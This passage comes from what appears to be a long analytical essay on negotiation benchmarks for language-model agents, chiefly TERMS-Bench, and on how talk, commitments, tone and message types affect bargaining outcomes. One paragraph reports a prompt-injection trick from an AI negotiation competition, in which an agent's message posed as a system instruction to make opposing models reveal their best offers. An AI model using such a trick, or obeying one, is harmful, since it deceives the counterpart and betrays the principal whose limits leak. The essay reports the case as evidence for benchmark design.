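They would also disappear if the seller followed a rule based only on prices, because it would ask 80 whatever the buyer said. A buyer that knew exactly what to say would do no better than a silent one. The problem is less severe in TERMS-Bench, where sellers usually lower their prices over several rounds and would eventually reach prices that many of the poorer buyers could afford. But those sellers still learn nothing from what the buyer says.

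Real bargainers may gain even more from talk than the theory predicts. Farrell and Rabin mention a 1995 experiment in which people who could talk realised more of the gains from trade than the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem allows. They take this to suggest that some people tell the truth even when they would gain by lying.

### Commitments and threats

The buyers in the shop talked about something that was already true or false. Bargainers also talk about what they will do next, and Farrell and Rabin propose two tests for such statements. A statement is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. It is self-committing if being believed gives the speaker a reason to do what they said. When two friends want to eat together, "I'm off to the restaurant on the corner" passes both tests.

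The threat "Sixty, or I walk" is much less credible. Suppose the buyer is willing to pay up to 90 and the seller is asking 70. The buyer wants the seller to believe the threat whether or not it is true. But if the seller refuses, the buyer would rather pay 70 and gain 20 than leave with nothing.

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that bargainers can make such statements believable by giving up their freedom to do anything else. In his best-known example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay only $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and will forfeit $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would then cost the buyer $22,000 in total, more than the house is worth to them. A seller who would rather take $16,000 than lose the sale has to give in.

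The bet can work only if the seller hears about it before deciding. The same is true of a threat, which Schelling defines as a commitment to respond to the other side's refusal in a way one would prefer not to. A successful threat never has to be carried out, so if a buyer threatens to walk away and the seller concedes, a log of economic acts would show the concession but not the threat that caused it.

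TERMS-Bench gives agents no way to bind themselves to a final price. A buyer can't withdraw a bid of 60, but it can always bid 61 in the next round. It can walk away, but that ends the negotiation and so can't serve as a warning. The decision rule reacts to firmness in an agent's prices, as described earlier, but an announcement that 60 is final is only text, so the buyer gains nothing by making it.

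Zhang and colleagues cite Schelling for the idea that keeping to constraints is itself strategic behaviour, and use it to justify counting how often agents break the rules of the game. Whether an agent follows the rules is a much narrower question than whether it can convince an opponent that it is unable to concede.

### Five messages with the same bid

To see what a decision and a price leave out, suppose a simulated seller needs at least 40 and is asking 70. It has a neutral stance and medium urgency. The evaluated buyer can pay at most 65 and repeats a bid of 50 in the third round, along with one of these messages:

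| Kind of message | Example | Possible effect on a human seller |
|---|---|---|
| Question | "Does the price matter more to you, or a quick sale?" | The seller's answer shows that it is in a hurry |
| Disclosure | "Here's a letter from my bank. I can't go above 65." | The seller stops holding out for 70 |
| Conditional promise | "If you come down to 58, I'll accept at once." | The seller makes one large concession |
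| Justification | "It's ten years old and the screen is scratched." | The seller lowers its estimate of what others would pay |
| Threat | "Come down to 55, or I'm leaving." | The seller gives way for fear of losing the sale |

According to the published formulas, the simulated seller accepts the bid about 55% of the time in every family except Adversarial. If it makes a counter-offer, it asks for about 62 before random noise is added. These figures are the same whether the buyer sends any of the five messages or none. The buyer might otherwise profit from the reply to its question, but the renderer has no information on whether the seller is in a hurry.

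The disclosure differs from the others because the seller can check it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes models of cheap talk from models where information is verifiable, so people can withhold it but can't lie. TERMS-Bench has no equivalent of a bank letter, and it forbids agents to reveal their reservation price. The ban is a sensible default against a tough opponent, but in the shop example a buyer's honest statement of their limit made the additional sales possible.

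A careless disclosure doesn't hurt an agent either, as the earlier example of "I might go to 60" showed, because the counterpart can't exploit it. A human seller who read "I could stretch to 65" would have a reason to hold out for a price close to 65. The benchmark therefore doesn't reward an agent for choosing its words well.

What people say in a negotiation can change what is for sale. In one of the Craigslist conversations that He and colleagues collected, the seller of a television listed at $275 offered to take $245 and perhaps deliver it free. The buyer asked for $225 with delivery, and they agreed. A benchmark that records only the price can't distinguish this deal from a sale at $225 without delivery.

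Other buyers appealed to sympathy, including one who wanted an item for a very sick mother. He et al. acknowledge that their short codes "cannot capture the full meaning of an utterance", so they gave the component that writes the sentences access to the whole conversation. Their codes at least mark when somebody asks a question or supplies information, which a record of decisions and prices does not.

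#### Learning to persuade without a listener

The same limitation affects training. The buyer that Liu and colleagues trained learned to argue for its prices because the seller read the arguments. If the seller were a rule that responded only to prices, better arguments could not directly lower the price, so reinforcement learning would do little to encourage them.

In Zhang and colleagues' automatic optimisation of GPT-5's instructions, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 suggested revisions after being given the scores from practice negotiations. The final instructions advised GPT-5 to mention comparable prices, budget limits and alternatives, and to use phrases such as "near my limit" and "final offer" in late rounds. GPT-5's average score on 1,800 test episodes rose from 0.674 to 0.776. But the decision rule did not take messages as input, so the practice scores contained no evidence that these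 phrases persuade anyone. The advice presumably came from Claude's existing knowledge of negotiation.

Zhang and colleagues also link each model's bargaining style to its language. They describe GPT-5.4 as an "accepter" and note that in one episode it stayed cordial and never wrote anything firm enough to slow its own concessions. Firmer wording could not have influenced the simulated buyer, but at most it might have made GPT-5.4 hesitate to contradict its own earlier message.

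The episode is also a poor example of weakness. The paper reports GPT-5.4's share of the surplus as roughly zero, but the printed prices imply that it took all of the surplus, apart from rounding. GPT-5.4, the seller, thanked the buyer for staying engaged, but it needed at least 17.8, the buyer could pay up to 29.7, and they agreed on 29.72.

### When the price carries the message

A price can itself be a message, which contradicts another assumption behind adding words last, that acts and messages are cleanly divided. Backus, Blake and Tadelis (2019), in *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling*, studied millions of online bargaining interactions. Items listed at multiples of $100 received offers 8–12% lower but were 15–25% more likely to sell. Backus and colleagues argue that some sellers use a round number to show that they will cut the price for a quick sale. Patterns they found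 in real-estate transactions suggest that something similar happens there.

The trade-off keeps the signal informative, much as the risk of losing a seller kept keen buyers honest in the shop example. Suppose an item with a precise asking price gets an offer of $150 and sells 40% of the time. Taking the middle of each range, a round price would bring an offer of $135 and a 48% chance of a sale. If the sale happens at the offered price, the seller's average gain is:

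| Seller's reservation price | Precise asking price | Round asking price |
|---|---|---|
| $30 | 0.40 × $120 = $48.00 | 0.48 × $105 = $50.40 |
| $100 | 0.40 × $50 = $20.00 | 0.48 × $35 = $16.80 |

The seller who would take $30 does better with the round price, and the seller who needs $100 does better with the precise one. With these invented starting figures, a seller who needs $60 does equally well with either. Buyers are right to treat a round price as a sign of flexibility, even though the seller has written nothing about it.

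The decision rule in TERMS-Bench treats a price only as a quantity. Asking a simulated buyer for 69.50 instead of 70 raises the probability of acceptance by less than one percentage point, and only because 69.50 is lower. Claude's offers of 88, 83 and 79 were whole numbers, but the simulated buyer could not infer anything from that.

The rule treats the speed of an agent's concessions as a signal, but it never uses the agent's prices to estimate that agent's limit. In the early rounds, a simulated seller that rejects two bids of 10 makes the same next offer as one that rejects two bids of 50. A human seller might conclude that the buyer who bid 10 had much less money or wasn't serious. So besides taking no text as input, the rule ignores some of what agents communicate through prices.

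### Why Cicero had to filter its messages

Cicero, Meta's 2022 program for playing Diplomacy, also planned before writing its messages. Diplomacy is a game of alliances for seven players. They negotiate in private, where their promises are not binding, and then all reveal their moves at once.

Cicero's planning module predicted what the other players would do, partly from their messages, and chose Cicero's moves. It then passed the intended moves to a language model, which wrote messages consistent with them. This helped keep the messages relevant and mostly honest, but an honest message could reveal a plan to the player it was meant to be used against. If Cicero intended to invade a neighbour, for example, an honest note to that neighbour could prompt a defence.

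Meta's researchers therefore added filters. One estimated how the recipient would respond to each draft message and discarded drafts that would make Cicero's planned moves less successful. Cicero had already chosen those moves, but the message could still change how well they worked, so choosing it was another strategic decision that required a second round of planning.

TERMS-Bench leaves the reservation price off the renderer's form, which prevents the most obvious version of this problem. Cicero's designers couldn't leave out its plans in the same way, because a player that wants an ally's support has to tell the ally something about them.

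### The designers' reply

Zhang and colleagues can answer that they built a different kind of test. Their stated aim is "diagnostic control" rather than absolute realism. The skills they list include respecting one's own limit, recognising when no deal is possible, adapting to urgency and concessions, responding to opening offers, and using tone without letting it override the prices, but not persuading the counterpart. They name studies with people and negotiations over several issues as next steps.

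There is also a practical reason to leave persuasion out: a rule that rewarded it would need a formula for what persuades. Designers could lower the seller's price by 5 whenever the buyer mentions a rival offer, but the number would be arbitrary, and agents would score well by learning to mention one. Using a language model as the listener would avoid the arbitrary formula, but it would again confound the effects of wording with those of economic decisions.

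The remaining task is still hard. As described earlier, GPT-5 took far more of the bargaining zone when it knew the counterpart's reservation price. The counterpart ignored persuasion in both cases, so a failure to persuade can't explain the gap. An agent that can't estimate an opponent's limit or pace its own concessions has a weakness that also matters against people.

The reply is less convincing where the benchmark's description is broader than its rule. According to the paper's abstract, negotiation requires "strategic communication", and the interface invites agents to justify and to signal. The surplus share measures only how an agent responds to messages, but a reader could easily assume it also measures how well the agent influences others with its own.

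Designers could restore some of these strategic moves without letting free text into the decision rule. They could add a "final offer" act that the program enforces, so a buyer who declares 60 final can no longer bid 61. They could also let an agent disclose a limit that the program confirms as true. A published formula could determine how the counterpart responds to each, and researchers could still replay every negotiation exactly. This would cover Schelling's commitments and the bank letter, but not the scratched screen or the sick mother, whose effect depends on how the listener interprets the words.

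## What happens when words can reach the decision

Unlike TERMS-Bench, several experiments have let both sides react to words, and some repeated the same negotiation without messages. Removing the messages often changed average prices little, but sometimes changed agreement rates, speed and the spread of prices a lot.

### The same price by a different route

In *Language of Bargaining* (Heddaya, Dworkin and colleagues, 2023), pairs of people bargained over a house with an asking price of $240,000. The house was worth $235,000 to the buyer and $225,000 to the seller, so the bargaining zone was $10,000 wide. Each participant bargained twice, in the same role but with a new partner. They talked over Zoom with their cameras off in one round and took turns typing into a chat that accepted only numbers in the other. A pair that failed to agree earned no bonus.

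| | Numbers only | Talking |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations | 230 | 178 |
| Average agreed price | $229,900 | $229,800 |
| Standard deviation of agreed prices | $10,400 | $3,100 |
| Pairs that agreed | 90.0% | 97.2% |
| New offers per negotiation | 17.9 | 6.1 |
| Average duration | 9.5 minutes | 6.5 minutes |

Both sides gained from talking because fewer negotiations failed, although the average price did not change. With missed deals counted as zero, the buyers' average surplus share rose from about 0.46 with numbers only to 0.51 with talking, and the sellers' share rose from 0.44 to 0.47.

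Prices that all lie within a $10,000 zone can have a standard deviation of at most $5,000. The standard deviation was larger among the pairs who couldn't talk, so some of them must have agreed on prices outside the zone, where one side paid more or accepted less than the house was worth to them. Among the pairs who talked, nearly a third of deals were at exactly $230,000, going by the counts Heddaya and colleagues report. Talking may have made it easier to settle on a round number.

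The experiment compares spoken conversation with typed numbers, so words alone may not explain the effect. People on Zoom could also hear each other's tone of voice and reply more quickly. Their turns lasted 12.5 seconds on average, compared with 28.9 seconds when they typed.

Language models didn't benefit in the same way. Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (*LLM Rationalis?*, 2025) gave the same house negotiation to four small OpenAI models. Each model played both sides in 100 negotiations. Allowing language instead of only numbers changed the median price by at most $500. The spread of prices was also similar, but negotiations with language took slightly more turns.

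However, two of the models had a median price of $225,000 in both versions. This was the seller's limit, so better arguments from the buyer could hardly have lowered it. The instructions for a related set of scenarios gave the buyer a target of $225,000. If the main experiment used the same target, the instructions may have determined the price more than the bargaining did. The main tables also don't report agreement rates, the outcome that talking improved most for people.

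Shah and colleagues also reanalysed the human data and report that the range of the middle half of prices was about as narrow without talking as with it. This suggests that a minority of extreme deals caused the large standard deviation in the numbers-only version. The finding is uncertain because their table gives different spreads for buyers and sellers, which should be identical since each deal has only one price.

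### Shifts that cancel out

An average over several models can hide opposite effects. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had language models negotiate a supply contract, which sets a quantity of goods and a total payment. Only the buyer knows whether demand will be high or low. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba each played both sides in 240 negotiations with messages and 240 in which they could only make numerical offers and accept or reject them.

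Without messages, the agreement rate fell from 98.9% to 96.4%, and the average number of rounds rose from 2.98 to 3.15. The buyers' average share of the gains barely moved, but four models had statistically significant shifts:

| Model | Buyer's share with messages | Buyer's share with numbers only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39.8% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41.9% | 51.3% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 51.4% | 45.9% |
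| Gemini-3-Pro | 53.9% | 50.2% |
| All nine models | 53.5% | 54.8% |

Removing the messages helped the buyer when either of the two OpenAI models played both sides, and helped the seller when either of the two Gemini models did. A company that switched off free text to make its purchasing agent safer could therefore gain or lose money, depending on the model.

Liang and Xu conclude that the OpenAI models negotiate more effectively as sellers when they can use language. The results would be the same if these models were too easily persuaded as buyers. The experiment can't distinguish the two explanations, because it paired each model with itself and removed both sides' messages at once. A further test could remove only the buyer's messages or only the seller's.

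The evidence is also weaker for Gemini-3-Pro than for the other three models. The probability of a shift at least as large arising by chance is 3.3% for Gemini-3-Pro, which isn't very low when researchers test nine models, and 0.3% or less for the other three.

GPT-4o-mini had the largest shift, but its shares are hard to interpret because some deals left one side with a loss, which produced shares below 0% or above 100%. The published effect size implies a standard deviation of about 74 percentage points, which would be impossible if all shares were between 0% and 100%. In one part of the experiment, more than half of this model's deals left one side with a loss.

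The other five models had no detectable shift, but language may still have affected them. If their results varied as much as GPT-5-mini's, 240 negotiations per condition would be enough to reliably detect only shifts of about 9 percentage points or more. The buyer's share for Alibaba's Qwen3-32B fell from 66.8% to 60.2%, which might be a real effect or chance.

A party's share also doesn't measure the total gain, which isn't fixed here because the parties negotiate the quantity as well as the payment. A party's share can rise while the combined gain shrinks. Qwen3-32B realised 85.7% of the possible combined gain without messages and 96.1% with them. This loss without messages is larger than the average loss across the nine models, and it doesn't appear in the buyer's share.

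### More deals, on different terms

Words can also change which negotiations end in a deal, so that an average over completed deals compares different sets of negotiations.

In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) invited people to write instructions for negotiating agents, all of which ran on GPT-4o-mini. In the final round, 197 agents negotiated with one another over the price of a chair, a rental contract and an employment contract. The results below come from an earlier version of the study, which covers 180,098 negotiations. The published version covers 182,812, according to Liang and Xu. Another language model rated how strongly each set of instructions emphasised warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy, from 0 to 100.

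Agents with warmer instructions reached more deals. In the two contract negotiations, which involved several issues, they earned fewer points per deal but more points overall. For example, suppose a cold agent closes 60% of its negotiations and earns 2,200 points per deal, while a warm agent closes 75% and earns 2,100. If an agent gets 500 points when there is no deal, as in the competition, the cold agent averages 1,520 points per negotiation and the warm agent averages 1,700.

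Cold agent: 0.60 × 2,200 + 0.40 × 500 = 1,520

Warm agent: 0.75 × 2,100 + 0.25 × 500 = 1,700

The warm agent does better overall, but a table of completed deals would rank it second.

The competition doesn't establish that warm wording caused the extra deals. Vaccaro and colleagues did not assign warmth at random, and the people who wrote warm instructions may have given other useful advice too. One successful agent, described in MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), had instructions to behave like a therapist, build rapport and use what it learned "to get every drop of value" from the deal. Its results could have come from its friendly sentences, its questions or its pricing. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told MIT Sloan that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives and is likely to keep negotiating anyway.

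Another agent exploited the fact that its opponents were language models. In a message that looked like a system instruction, it asked the opponent to list its opening, middle and best offers and promised that the answers would stay hidden. Some opponents complied. The agent claimed a lot of value, but this is little evidence of how well it could persuade a person. An opponent that reads free text can be swayed by such tricks as well as by good arguments.

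In *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation*, Eom and Khandwekar (2026) changed the language instead of the tone. They took 12 items from the Craigslist conversations collected by He and colleagues, and had Gemini 3.6 Flash play both buyer and seller in English and in Korean. They also varied whether the seller needed cash quickly and whether the buyer's instructions were cooperative, neutral or headstrong. Three runs of each combination gave 432 negotiations, of which 430 were usable.

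The agents reached a deal in 52.5% of negotiations in English and 77.3% in Korean. The difference depended on the buyer:

| Buyer's instructions | Deals in English | Deals in Korean |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| Neutral | 25.0% | 73.6% |
| Headstrong | 34.0% | 59.7% |

The buyers' first offers were almost the same in both languages. The difference arose later, because sellers conceded 0.35 more in Korean, on a scale where 0 is the buyer's target price and 1 is the seller's. Eom and Khandwekar could measure this exactly because every turn contained a structured action and price as well as a sentence.

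The average agreed price was also lower in Korean, at 0.26 on the same scale compared with 0.51 in English. But these averages give equal weight to six combinations of buyer and seller instructions, and in English one combination produced only four deals and another only five. The parties had target prices instead of reservation prices, so nobody can calculate their shares of the surplus or determine how many of the additional Korean deals were worth making.

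A repetition with another model, Qwen3.7 Flash, produced a difference in the same direction. The agreement rate was 34.7% in English and 48.6% in Korean, but the confidence interval for the difference extends down to zero.

Eom and Khandwekar translated the instructions along with the conversation, so "headstrong" might sound milder in Korean. *The Language of Bargaining* (2026), which has almost the same title as Heddaya and colleagues' paper, offers some evidence against this explanation. It used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Acceptance rates were lower in Gujarati and Punjabi than in English, and writing the players' instructions in the language of the conversation instead of English made no systematic difference. The game and the languages were different, though, so this doesn't settle the question for Korean.

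Most agents in the TERMS-Bench experiments did slightly better without messages, but only the evaluated agent reacts to words there, so messages can't help the two sides reach a compromise. When people talked about the house, both sides could adjust to what they heard. Removing messages can therefore help an agent in one test and reduce the number of deals in another.

### Assigning the tone at random

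Designers can let words affect the result and still find out what caused a change. The simplest way is to assign the counterpart's tone label at random instead of basing it on stance. Friendly and hostile messages would then come from the same mix of counterparts on average, so the label would have to be the cause of any consistent difference in the agent's surplus share.

This works only if the model that receives the label doesn't also set the prices. *Deal Me Maybe* (2026) describes an experiment that assigned emotions to buyer and seller agents through their instructions. The buyer's emotion affected whether the talks broke off, and the seller's affected its concessions. But an agent told to be angry may both bargain and write differently, so the experiment measured the combined effect. The paper also acknowledges that it can't fully separate emotion from the way models respond to instructions.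 If a decision rule set the prices and a renderer wrote the messages, the assigned emotion would change only the writing.

The drawback of a random tone is that it contains no information about the counterpart. The best agent would ignore it, so the test could detect agents misled by tone but couldn't reward agents that read it well.

Designers could compromise by randomising the tone in half of the episodes, without telling the agent which ones. As described earlier, an informative positive label raises the probability of a conciliatory counterpart from 33% to 73%. If half of the labels were random, with the same overall frequency of positive ones, it would raise the probability to only 53%:

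0.545 / (0.545 + 0.295 + 0.18) ≈ 0.53

Each number is the average of the informative probability for one stance (0.75, 0.25 or 0.02) and the random probability, 0.34. Reading tone would still be worthwhile, but less so. The researchers would also have half as many episodes for each question.

### Replaying the same counterparts

Researchers can also run every negotiation twice, keeping the reservation prices, hidden type and random draws the same and changing only the messages. An unusually tough counterpart then affects both results, so its effect largely cancels out when researchers subtract one from the other.

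The saving is large because surplus shares vary a lot between episodes. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.243, which is close to what Claude's results in TERMS-Bench imply, and researchers want to detect a difference of 0.04. They accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of finding the difference if it exists. These two requirements correspond to the standard values 1.96 and 0.84. Without pairing, the number of episodes needed in each condition is:

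*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.243² / 0.04² ≈ 580

That makes 1,160 negotiations. Zhang and colleagues compared 600 episodes with messages to 240 without. Their comparison had only about a 58% chance of detecting a difference of this size, so it's unsurprising that some of their intervals included zero.

With pairing, the requirement falls in proportion to the correlation *r* between the two results for the same counterpart. The number of pairs is 580 × (1 − *r*):

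| Correlation between paired results | Negotiations per condition |
|---|---|
| 0 | 580 |
| 0.5 | 290 |
| 0.8 | 116 |

In practice, the two negotiations may be less correlated than hoped. As soon as the agent makes a different offer, the counterpart's prices change too, and the negotiations become less alike. Language models also vary from run to run, so an agent may bid differently even when it reads the same text. Researchers can measure this variation by running one condition twice. If those two runs differ as much as runs with different messages do, the messages probably have little effect.

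Researchers would need about 1,160 unpaired episodes for each model in each condition, or 4,640 in total, to establish that messages help one model by 0.04 more than another. Liang and Xu's results suggest that this comparison is of practical interest, because language shifted the gains in opposite directions for different models.

Reusing counterparts within a condition also increases the required sample size, from 580 to about 750 if each counterpart appears twice and its two results have a correlation of 0.3. Eom and Khandwekar dealt with a similar problem by treating their 12 items, instead of the 430 negotiations, as the independent observations.

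Pairing makes an effect easier to detect, but it doesn't show which part of the message caused it. If one version contains a friendly sentence with an invented deadline and the other contains no message, the comparison measures the combined effect of the friendliness and the deadline.

### A rule that reads a few kinds of message

To reward persuasion, designers have to let the agent's words influence the counterpart. They can limit that influence by sorting each message into one of a few types, such as a question, a disclosure or a threat, and passing only the type to the decision rule. If *K* stands for the types of the agent's messages so far, the rule from the earlier comparison becomes:

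*a* = rule(*θ*, *A*, *K*, *ε*)

The counterpart's decisions now depend on text, but only through *K*. Rewriting a message without changing its type does not change the counterpart's next act, given the same offers and random draws. Researchers can test this by replaying the negotiation, and they can change one type at a time to measure its effect on the outcome.

Suppose a simulated seller needs at least 40 and is asking 70, and the buyer can pay at most 65. The seller would normally close 26% of the distance to its limit and ask for about 62 next. A published formula might increase this to 36% after a disclosure, and the seller would ask for about 59. The disclosure would lower the next price by 3 points, or 0.12 of the 25-point bargaining zone.

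This kind of rule has precedents. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, all agents used the same underlying strategy for choosing moves, but only some could communicate, by proposing agreements to one another through a fixed protocol. Those agents won up to 2.49 times as often as the others, so structured messages can matter a great deal even without free text. In *Agent-based persuasion model with concessions dependent on emotion and time beliefs*, which deals with haggling, an agent's concessions depend partly on emotion.

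#### When the classifier is wrong

The weak point is the classifier that assigns each message's type. Suppose it recognises 80% of disclosures and wrongly labels 10% of other messages as disclosures. The measured benefit of a disclosure would then fall from 3 points to 3 × (0.80 − 0.10) = 2.1. Researchers who know the error rates can correct for this.

Errors that differ between agents are more serious. One agent might write "I can't go above 65", which the classifier recognises 95% of the time. Another might write "65 is rather where things end for me", which the classifier recognises 65% of the time. The first agent would gain 0.9 points more on average from the same disclosure, or about 0.036 of the zone. That is almost as large as the difference of 0.04 in the calculation above, but it would arise entirely because the classifier recognises plain phrasing more reliably, which is the kind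 of confounding the decision rule was meant to remove.

Such errors are likely because even people disagree about the purpose of a sentence. When two trained assistants labelled 24 of Heddaya and colleagues' conversations with six kinds of bargaining move, their agreement was 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Shah and colleagues had a language model label negotiation strategies and report an average agreement of 0.62 with human reviewers. In *Emotionally-Aware Agents for Dispute Resolution* (2025), language models labelled emotions in arguments between buyers and sellers much better than an older type of model did, but their relative performance varied by task.

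Extracting numbers is much easier. Liang and Xu used one language model to read the final terms of each contract and checked 300 negotiations with a second model. The two models always agreed on whether a deal existed and disagreed about the payment in only one of the 276 deals. A rule that depends on what price the agent mentioned is therefore more reliable than one that depends on whether the agent was threatening to leave.

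Designers can avoid the classifier by having the agent choose the type itself, in a separate field like the one for its price. For example, the agent would select "disclosure", enter 65 and write any sentence. This removes the classifier's errors, but the test would then measure only whether an agent knows when to disclose a limit, not how convincingly it does so.

The classifier does have one advantage over a language model that makes the decisions itself. A message with hidden instructions, like the one in the negotiation competition, might cause the classifier to assign the wrong type, but the sender would gain no more than the formula allows for the most favourable type and couldn't make the counterpart reveal its limit.

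#### Choosing the formula

The formula also has to prevent agents from sending the most profitable type of message every time. One solution is to make that type risky. For example, a threat could lower the price a buyer expects to pay from 62 to 57 but make the seller walk away 20% of the time.

| Buyer's reservation price | Gain without a threat | Average gain with a threat |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 28 | 0.8 × 33 = 26.4 |
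| 75 | 13 | 0.8 × 18 = 14.4 |

Only the buyer with less to lose should make the threat. A good agent would have to judge its own position instead of repeating a phrase that works. The threat would also give the seller accurate information about the buyer, for the same reason that claims of low interest can be informative in the cheap-talk models described earlier.

The 5 points and the 20% are invented, and the ranking of agents could depend on them. Zhang and colleagues describe their price rule as based on the negotiation literature, not as an estimated model of human behaviour. There is less evidence to guide a rule for threats and disclosures. Heddaya and colleagues' labelled conversations could provide starting values, although people who make threats may also set prices differently from others. A better source would be an experiment in which a scripted buyer makes everyone the same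 offers and randomly adds a threat, a disclosure or nothing. Until someone runs it, designers could publish results for several plausible formulas and check whether the same agents rank highest.
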